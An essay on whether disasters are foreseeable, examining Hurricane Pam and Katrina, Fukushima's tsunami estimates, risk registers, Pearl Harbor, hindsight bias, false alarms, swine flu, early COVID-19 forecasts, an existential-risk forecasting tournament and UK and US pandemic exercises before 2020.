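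According to Grist (2010), Clarke applies the term to most corporate contingency plans. That seems too broad, because a company can test its plan for a warehouse fire. The term does fit BP's plan for spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which covered walruses, which do not live there, and listed a wildlife expert who had died years before the company's 2010 spill.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met in Louisiana to plan a response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that floods New Orleans. According to the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), they assumed that about 300,000 people would not leave in time, 97% of communications would fail, and more than 60,000 people would die. They also expected hospital generators to fail and local rescuers to become victims. Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. It killed far fewer people, between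 about 1,400 and 1,800 depending on the count, but the scenario was accurate in most other ways.

The planners had anticipated the right disaster, but they ran out of time and money. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report, gives the history of the project, which began after Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998. State officials asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no response at the time. Work started in 2001, then stalled over budgets, staff transfers and disagreements about its scope. When money arrived in 2004, officials had to spend it by the end of September, so they reversed the normal order, holding the exercise first and writing the plan from it.

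FEMA still found the proposal too expensive, and the state dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses said that existing plans already covered evacuation. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins blamed the funding cuts, which she said had also led planners to simulate a milder storm. Both explanations can be true, since an agency short of money will cut topics it thinks existing plans already cover.

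Organisers postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. At a transport workshop in late July 2005, officials judged that planning for transporting people was less than 10% complete, and called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before landfall. No level of government arranged those buses. New Orleans had reserved some buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck. Rescuers then took thousands of people from the water to dry ground, much as the Pam plan proposed, but many waited for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

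Officials also disagreed about what the Pam plan committed them to. According to the House Select Committee, some local officials regarded it as a contract that bound FEMA, whereas the contractor meant it as a guide for state and local governments to turn into detailed plans. A FEMA official said the state had made progress on only one of its six priorities, medical evacuation. He had an obvious interest in blaming the state, but the dispute shows how each side could believe the other was handling the problem.

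Katrina therefore supports this view only in part. The people closest to the danger were planning for the right disaster, while their superiors in Washington concentrated on terrorism. PBS (2006) counted two hurricane drills among more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004. But according to the same Senate committee's *Hurricane Katrina*, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, repeatedly told White House officials that the agency could not handle a catastrophe and needed more money and staff. Weak incentives explain their refusal at least as well as lost information does.

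### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami more than 15 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant lost almost all its power, and three reactors melted down. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had spent decades revising its estimate of the largest likely tsunami. The figures appear in the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

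| Date | Assumed or estimated height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | 3.1 m | Highest wave at a nearby port in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Civil engineers' method, using historical records |
| 2008 | More than 15 m | A large earthquake off Fukushima itself |
| 2008 | More than 9 m | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 |

TEPCO designed its defences around the first two rows and never acted on the others. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court testimony to explain why. In 2002, a government earthquake body warned that a magnitude-8 earthquake could cause a tsunami anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. TEPCO's tsunami specialists accepted the warning, and in spring 2008 a contractor calculated that the water could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The specialists began to study a breakwater and a seawall.

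On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the question and to keep the old design height in the meantime. One specialist testified that he "lost heart", and his manager saw the decision as buying time. The water level was now officially unknown, but only because Muto had sent it out for study. In 2009 the specialists proposed a joint team with other departments, and an equipment manager objected that he couldn't ask busy manufacturers to design for an unknown level.

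The specialists seem to have had only two chances to discuss tsunami risk with Muto. Their manager encouraged them to take up smoking so they could meet their superiors in the smoking room. The head of the department above them later called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject, and his deputy told prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds for opposing measures against a 15.7-metre wave.

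TEPCO justified its delay by saying that the highest estimate used an earthquake model from another stretch of coast and that researchers had not finished modelling the 869 tsunami. These were fair reasons to doubt the estimates, but they did not justify going almost three years without adding any protection. The nuclear regulator received TEPCO's calculations in 2009 and again four days before the 2011 tsunami, but did not demand any construction. It was also dealing with an earlier scandal over falsified records and with earthquake damage at another plant, which may have been decoys in Turner's sense.

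The clearest example of planning for the wrong disaster is a drill at TEPCO's Fukushima plant in late February 2011. Staff practised for a power failure after an earthquake, but the exercise assumed that the backup generators would start working again. TEPCO later said that losing nearly all power was beyond its assumptions. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Wrap-up and Recommendations* says this was true only because TEPCO had excluded the possibility without any basis.

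Okuyama compares TEPCO's managers with those who overrode the engineers before the Challenger launch, but Vaughan rejects that account of Challenger. It may fit Fukushima better, because TEPCO's tsunami specialists never came to see the danger as acceptable, and managers who knew less overruled them. Some failures are plain misconduct. In September 2026, two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026).

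A seawall might not have saved the plant. Japan's Supreme Court reasoned in 2022 that a wall based on the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The close match between the estimate and the actual wave was also partly luck, because the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9 and released about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude-8 one. Watertight doors and spare generators on higher ground would have depended much less on the wave's exact height. Courts have also disagreed about blame. In 2022 one ordered four former executives to pay ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned that ruling in June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami, according to Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

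### Risk registers

Many governments list dangers in a risk register, which usually scores each one for likelihood and impact. Pandemics featured on many registers before 2020, and academics writing in The Conversation suggested reasons why governments did little about them. Registers can contain too much information, and their charts can make ministers overconfident by giving an illusion of completeness, precision and control. Politicians who notice how many assumptions the scores depend on can dismiss them as speculation.

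Registers often describe each danger with a single "reasonable worst case", the worst version planners think plausible enough to prepare for. This gives hospitals and police a common target, but it leaves out anything worse and anything that takes a different form. British planners, for example, built their main pandemic plan around influenza. Engineers designing the New Orleans levees similarly used a "standard project hurricane", of a strength they expected once in 200 to 300 years. Even if they had the odds right, the chance of a storm at least that strong in the 40 years before Katrina was roughly 13% to 18%.

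Separate entries also hide the connections between risks. Suppose a severe flood and a long power cut each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they were independent, both would happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if half of severe floods caused a long power cut, both would happen about once in 200 years, 50 times as often. A chart that plots each risk as a separate dot would look the same in either case.

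Japan had planned separately for earthquakes and nuclear accidents. Its emergency centre for Fukushima Daiichi was about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake blocked roads and cut power and communications, and radiation then forced the staff to leave the centre, which had no air filters. Three days before the earthquake, the regulator had asked for a review of combined disasters.

The academics writing in The Conversation recommend publishing registers and regularly testing preparations against them. New Zealand had not published its register, which reduced the pressure to act on it. Publishing a register would probably help, but it would not fix a badly chosen scenario.

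### Organisations that stay safe

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have fewer serious accidents than their work would suggest. Their cases included US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that staff constantly trained and looked for small failures, and could report their own mistakes without automatic punishment. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing, while TEPCO's tsunami specialists had no comparable authority.

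Other scholars were more sceptical. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Scott Sagan later found many dangerous incidents in the American nuclear forces, despite their good safety record. The carriers' methods also depend on practice. A flight deck crew handles many landings a day and sees its errors at once, while a pandemic planner may wait decades to find out whether a plan works.

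The nuclear plants near Fukushima are a better comparison because they faced the same rare event. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above sea level, after the engineer Yanosuke Hirai pressed for more height than estimates required. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, met a wave of about 13 metres and shut down safely. At the Tokai No. 2 plant, further south, the operator had been raising the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new local estimate. The wave came within a metre of the top, and enough pumps survived to cool the reactor. These cases suggest that companies could act on uncertain tsunami estimates. But Onagawa's safety seems to have depended heavily on one persistent engineer, so the cases don't show that one kind of organisation always acts on such estimates.

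### Useful plans and selective inquiries

Planning can help even when the plan is unfinished or wrong. Louisiana officials used lessons from the Hurricane Pam exercise and earlier storms to improve their plan for reversing inbound motorway lanes, and more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before Katrina. Doctors used triage centres designed in the workshops. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, told the Senate that it had saved lives. She had a commercial interest in saying so, but most participants also found the draft plans useful.

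The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed New York's emergency operations centre. Officials moved it to a pier they had been setting up for a drill the next day, on handing out drugs after a biological attack. The drill was for the wrong disaster, but it supplied a building, equipment and people who were used to working together. BP's paragraphs on walruses probably could not have done the same. The benefit of planning seems to come more from practising together and buying things that can be used elsewhere than from the written plan.

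A more serious objection to all three theories is that their evidence comes from inquiries that start with a disaster and work backwards. A large organisation's files will nearly always contain a memo warning of some danger, and investigators seldom examine similar organisations that ignored similar memos and had no accident. According to a discussion of Turner in the newsletter ccrm90, the starting date of an incubation period is also somewhat arbitrary, since every cause has earlier causes.

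This objection applies less to the Hurricane Pam exercise than to Fukushima. FEMA had chosen 25 disaster scenarios by risk and picked a hurricane in New Orleans to study first, so nobody had to search the files afterwards for a warning. The 15.7-metre tsunami estimate for Fukushima was one disputed calculation among several, and it looks decisive now largely because the water rose about that high.

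## The view that catastrophes only look foreseeable afterwards

Sceptics think that hindsight shapes most stories of ignored warnings, including the one about the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate for Fukushima. Experts warn of many disasters, most of which never happen. After a disaster, people pick out the warning that came true and ask why nobody listened to it. On this view, many apparent failures to act were reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

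### Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 Americans. The United States had been reading Japan's diplomatic code for more than a year. That September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships were in each. The message looks like preparation for an air raid once you know what happened next.

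Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why the attack did not look foreseeable at the time. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to the coming event, from noise, the clues that point elsewhere or nowhere. Tokyo was asking for reports on ships in other ports as well as Pearl Harbor. Other evidence suggested a Japanese advance into South-East Asia or Siberia, and the clues were spread across several agencies, some of which kept theirs secret from the others. On 27 November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. Some of the noise was accurate, since Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor.

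The same thing happened on a smaller scale that morning. Radar operators on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the attack, but the officer they telephoned knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a foreword to the book that people fail to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and that real life, unlike films, has no music to announce the climax (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

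Warnings about pandemics also had to compete for attention with warnings about other threats. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, warned of a worldwide outbreak of disease in an assessment that also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, competition between great powers and environmental change. Erik Dahl, who studies intelligence failures, cites this example in Just Security and asks where a policymaker who wanted to act on all these warnings would have started.

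### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Fischhoff set out to measure it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. The table shows the average estimates from one run of the experiment using the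 Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Students who were told no outcome | Students who were told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. On average the odds roughly doubled, and they rose more for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. The outcome students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats.

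Some of this could be sensible, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff addressed that objection in his second experiment by giving 80 students an outcome and asking them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome. Guessers who knew the outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This result is the most relevant to judging officials, because an inquiry has to do much the same thing when it asks what a minister should have known.

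Psychologists have since published more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, but attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. Of the three attempts listed in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, one with 890 participants found a clear effect and two later ones did not. The bias is probably real, though it may be less reliable than its fame suggests.

Hindsight bias also has limits as an explanation. Doubling the odds of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would raise the yearly chance from 1.7% to about 3.3%, which would still not make one seem obvious. This is a rough extrapolation, because even the least likely outcome in Fischhoff's experiments started at 6%. Hindsight can also affect which old documents people look for and how they read them, but it cannot explain why a Canadian government file contained a pandemic scenario in 2006.

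### Eleven false alarms in twelve

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 disease outbreak in 200 becomes a pandemic. An alarm sounds for 90% of the outbreaks that will become pandemics and for 5% of the rest. Out of 4,000 outbreaks:

- 20 become pandemics, and the alarm sounds for 18 of them
- 3,980 do not, and the alarm sounds for 199 of them

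The alarm therefore sounds 217 times, and 199 of those alarms are false. An official who ignores every alarm will be right about 11 times out of 12, and after a few years will probably look wiser than the people who run the system.

Acting on every alarm can still be worthwhile. Responding to all 217 means paying for about 12 responses per pandemic caught (217 ÷ 18), so the loss averted in each of those pandemics has to be more than about 12 times the cost of one response. If each response costs $10 billion, that is about $120 billion, less than 1% of the $16.1 trillion that Cutler and Summers estimated COVID-19 would cost the United States. If the response is a shutdown that costs $1 trillion, it has to avert $12 trillion, or about three-quarters of the total, and very few measures could do that. On these figures, it makes sense to make tests and start work on a vaccine at the first alarm,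 but to wait for better evidence before closing schools.

Officials could instead use a stricter alarm that sounded for 60% of future pandemics and 1% of other outbreaks. It would sound only about 52 times, and about three in four of those alarms would be false, but it would miss eight pandemics instead of two. The more sensitive alarm would require 165 more responses to catch six more pandemics, so it is better only if the loss averted by catching a pandemic is more than about 28 times the cost of a response. If a response costs $10 billion, the loss averted by catching a COVID-scale pandemic would easily exceed that threshold.

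These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. An official also doesn't have to decide at once. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses Pearl Harbor as its case, models an analyst who can raise the alarm now or wait until more is known. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond.

### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

In early 1976, a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that scientists thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people received one. The virus never spread beyond the base. In December, the government suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome,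 a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal, and the head of the CDC, David Sencer, lost his job. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people who received it.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the next health secretary in 1978. The experts they interviewed had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but Ford never saw a number. Even at 2%, the $135 million would have been justified if vaccination prevented about $6.8 billion of harm in a pandemic, which was less than half of 1% of gross domestic product in 1976. A pandemic like the one in 1918 would have done far more damage.

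Officials' real mistake was treating making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. They could have stored the vaccine and injected people only if the virus appeared somewhere else, as some scientists proposed at the time. Others replied that influenza could cross the country faster than nurses could vaccinate people. That was a serious argument in March, but a weaker one by October, when no other outbreak had appeared.

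In 2009 another swine influenza virus did spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. The pandemic was milder than many people had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, assuming each person would need two, and used fewer than six million. A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Journalists reported that some experts behind the WHO's guidance had done paid work for drug companies.

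The critics relied partly on a death toll that was much too low. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in 2012 researchers estimated that the virus had killed around 284,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. Fineberg, who led the official review of the WHO's response, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the agency's decisions. His committee concluded in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

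Having learned from 1976, American officials ordered the vaccine's ingredients in May 2009 and left the decision about whether to use them until later. But production was slow, and most doses arrived after infections had peaked in October. Americans complained about the delay, whereas critics in Europe complained that governments had bought too much vaccine.

### Whether people stop listening

False alarms would do far more harm if they made people ignore the next warning. Most of the evidence comes from tornadoes in the United States, where about three in four warnings are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They also estimated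 that false alarms caused about as many deaths as longer notice prevented, so forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by issuing more warnings.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and reached a different conclusion. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions. Most people did not know how often their warnings were false and overestimated their accuracy. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act.

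Deaths are better evidence than what people remember doing, which favours Simmons and Sutter. The county figures in the surveys may also be too crude to show an effect. Nearly a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the past five years had been false, and some of those counties probably had only a few warnings. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and Lim and colleagues' review of earlier research found results on both sides. In one survey of 804 people, the share of a county's warnings that were false predicted how people behaved, but not what they thought the share was.

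The National Weather Service seems to have sided with the pessimists about false alarms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, James Spann, a television forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, said he had no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Since 2012, forecasters have issued fewer false alarms, but they have missed more tornadoes and given shorter notice.

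Repeated alerts can lose their effect even when the danger is real. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov et al., 2025) tracked 580,000 phones during the 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. After the first alerts, the number of phones connected in the warned areas fell by 80% within 90 minutes. Later messages had less effect, perhaps because most people willing to leave had already gone. In Ukraine, people have responded less to air-raid alerts the longer they have lived under a state of emergency, and the accuracy of the alerts does not explain the decline.

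It is unclear how much of this applies to pandemics. A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year, while the two swine flu alarms came 33 years apart. After the false alarm of Hurricane Bertha in 1996, most South Carolina residents seem to have judged the next storm by the danger it posed. Politicians may be less forgiving, since Sencer lost his job after one false alarm. French governments let their stock of masks shrink in the decade after 2009, perhaps partly because the unused vaccine had embarrassed them.

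### Forecasts from early 2020

If COVID-19 was foreseeable, someone should have foreseen it by the time the virus was spreading, at the latest. On 17 January 2020, when China had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 1,700 people there had fallen ill by 12 January. On 31 January, researchers in Hong Kong warned in the *Lancet* that outbreaks in large cities around the world could become inevitable. In mid-February, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch predicted that 40% to 70% of the world's adults would catch the virus within a year. He was right that nobody would contain it, but he overestimated how fast it would spread. By October, the WHO estimated that about a tenth of the world's population had caught it.

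Other experts were reassuring. According to Just Security, intelligence officials told President Trump on 23 January that the virus "did not appear that deadly". Three days later Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, called the risk to the United States very low.

Crowds of forecasters did no better. On 20 February, a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) working for the company Good Judgment gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later. The WHO's count on 20 March was about 234,000. Investors were not expecting a pandemic either, since American share prices had reached a record high on 19 February.

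Even in mid-March, experts greatly underestimated how many cases would be reported within two weeks. In a survey on 16 and 17 March, 18 disease modellers and other specialists predicted on average that the United States would have about 20,000 reported cases by 29 March. It had more than 120,000. The count depended on how fast testing expanded as well as on the virus, which made it harder to predict. The same experts expected about 200,000 American deaths by the end of the year. The actual number was about 350,000, a much smaller proportional error over a much longer period.

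These forecasts support the sceptics on timing and numbers, but less so on whether a pandemic was coming. By early February, a minister could have read a credible warning in a leading medical journal. Dahl similarly distinguishes strategic warnings, that a pandemic will come some day, from tactical warnings, that a particular outbreak is becoming one. He thinks strategic warnings were plentiful. Tactical intelligence was poor, partly because the CDC missed at least half of the cases that entered the United States in January and February. Many leaders also ignored the warnings they did get.

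### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, tried to improve on one-off predictions by having people with different views argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and most of the others specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

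Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster, so for the long-range questions participants also predicted what the other participants would say, and the institute rewarded those who came closest. This encourages careful thought, but a person can be good at guessing colleagues' opinions even when those opinions are all wrong.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The figures below are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. In the AI rows, "specialists" means the AI experts.

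| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants in a forecasting study argued for four months but barely changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. One participant blamed the slow written discussions, saying he had forgotten the details by the time replies arrived.

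There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Professional forecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but the institute had not tested them.

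The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

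Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to how dangerous a person thought the century would be. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Applied to pandemics, it would have worked very well from 2010 until it failed in 2020. A good short-term record is therefore weak evidence that a person judges rare disasters well.

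AI has since gone far beyond the tournament's tests. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the 2026 olympiad. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI agents now often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

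The tournament's participants associated faster AI progress with greater danger, although faster progress does not by itself make AI more dangerous. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. All of these forecasts date from 2022, so they reflect expectations of slower AI progress than has since occurred.

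### Preparing without a date

Wohlstetter argued for preparing despite uncertainty, writing that "since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it". The admiral at Pearl Harbor needed to know roughly when an attack would come, because crews cannot stay on full alert for months. But supplies such as masks can be stored for years, so an official needs to know only that a pandemic is likely enough to make them worth buying.

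People who disagree about the odds can also agree about what to do. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was less than a fifth of the AI experts'. When Hadshar and the institute looked at how participants would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought the risk was small, but they probably also thought very little money was being spent on reducing it.

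A minister cannot work out when to close the schools from a range of risks alone, and a government that prepared for every plausible danger would run out of money. Planners also tend to base the range on what they already know. In his foreword, Schelling called this "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

A fair question is whether the danger already stood out from others in documents written before the disaster, and whether those documents proposed measures cheap enough to be worth taking even if the disaster never came. It would be unfair to blame an official for missing one clue among hundreds, or for not knowing in 2018 that a pandemic would begin in 2019.

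## Pandemic warnings and plans before COVID-19

Pandemics are a good case for that test because so many documents from before COVID-19 are now public. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, had the legal power to demand documents and disclosed more than 18,000 to the parties in its first stage. In the United States, a freedom of information request led to the release of the report on the largest exercise.

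### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

The table shows five of the best-known warnings. Three come from government exercises, in which officials act out or talk through their response to an imaginary outbreak.

| Exercise or report | Date | Disease imagined | Scale imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Alice, England | February 2016 | MERS, a coronavirus | 50 cases and 650 contacts |
| Exercise Cygnus, UK | October 2016 | Influenza | 200,000 to 400,000 UK deaths |
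| Crimson Contagion, US | August 2019 | Influenza | 586,000 US deaths |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | September 2019 | A respiratory virus | 50 to 80 million deaths worldwide |
| Event 201, New York | October 2019 | A new coronavirus | 65 million deaths worldwide |

England's chief medical officer asked for Exercise Alice because she was worried about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which had killed at least 591 of the 1,652 people known to have caught it. The 32 participants spent a day in London discussing an outbreak among pilgrims back from Saudi Arabia. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus (MERS-CoV)* (2016) records that they could not settle whether people exposed to the virus should isolate at home or go into enforced quarantine, perhaps in hotels. The 12 actions they asked for included a plan comparing the costs and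 benefits of the two options and a briefing paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before.

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Staff partly completed some of them, but not the quarantine plan or the paper on South Korea. The UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England, said that several of the actions had been outside its predecessor's remit (UKHSA, 2023). One official can write a briefing paper in a few weeks, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why nobody wrote the one on South Korea.

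Few people outside the health service could have noticed the omission. According to the law firm Leigh Day, the report became public only after a doctor, Moosa Qureshi, made freedom of information requests and complained to the regulator. The association representing local councils did not hear of the exercise until 2022. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reports that the organisers of a similar exercise in Scotland found a "clear gap" in preparedness over protective equipment.

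Exercise Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days, including ministers, health managers and staff from six prisons. It simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population would be infected and the vaccine had not yet arrived. The central finding in Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) was that British plans and resources were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Participants also based decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment on untested assumptions about how the public would react.

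The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), tourists carry a new influenza virus out of China and the first American case appears in Chicago. HHS concluded that it would lack authority over other departments, money for the response, and domestic factories for masks, needles and most of the drugs. The report was still a draft in October 2019, three months before COVID-19 reached the United States.

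Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both began about seven weeks into their simulated outbreaks. They were useful practice for dealing with overcrowded hospitals, but they skipped the earlier weeks, when testing and contact tracing can do the most good.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up in 2018, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated the death toll by scaling deaths from the 1918 influenza up to the present population. It also set targets for governments to meet by September 2020. By then, about a million people had died of COVID-19.

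Event 201 was the exercise that most closely resembled COVID-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation invited 15 leaders from business, government and public health to discuss a fictional coronavirus that spreads from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. They talked mostly about trade, money and misinformation. The organisers published their recommendations in January 2020 and then had to explain that they had not predicted COVID-19. The exercise shows that specialists considered a coronavirus pandemic plausible enough to hold an exercise about one. But the organisers had no power over governments, which could not have done much with the advice in three months anyway.

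### The 2011 influenza strategy

The UK's only pandemic strategy, which the health department published in 2011 and never updated, was for influenza. Officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die, which for the population of 2020 meant up to 837,500 deaths. They also assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so they aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

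The government's risk assessments included a second scenario, for a new infectious disease other than influenza. The 2019 version estimated 820,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic and 200 from the other disease. Officials had based the smaller number on SARS, the coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003, and assumed basic contact tracing would stop an outbreak. They therefore planned to contain a small outbreak or endure a huge one, but had no plan to contain a huge one. COVID-19's death toll fell between the two estimates, at about 230,000 people in the UK according to The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association.

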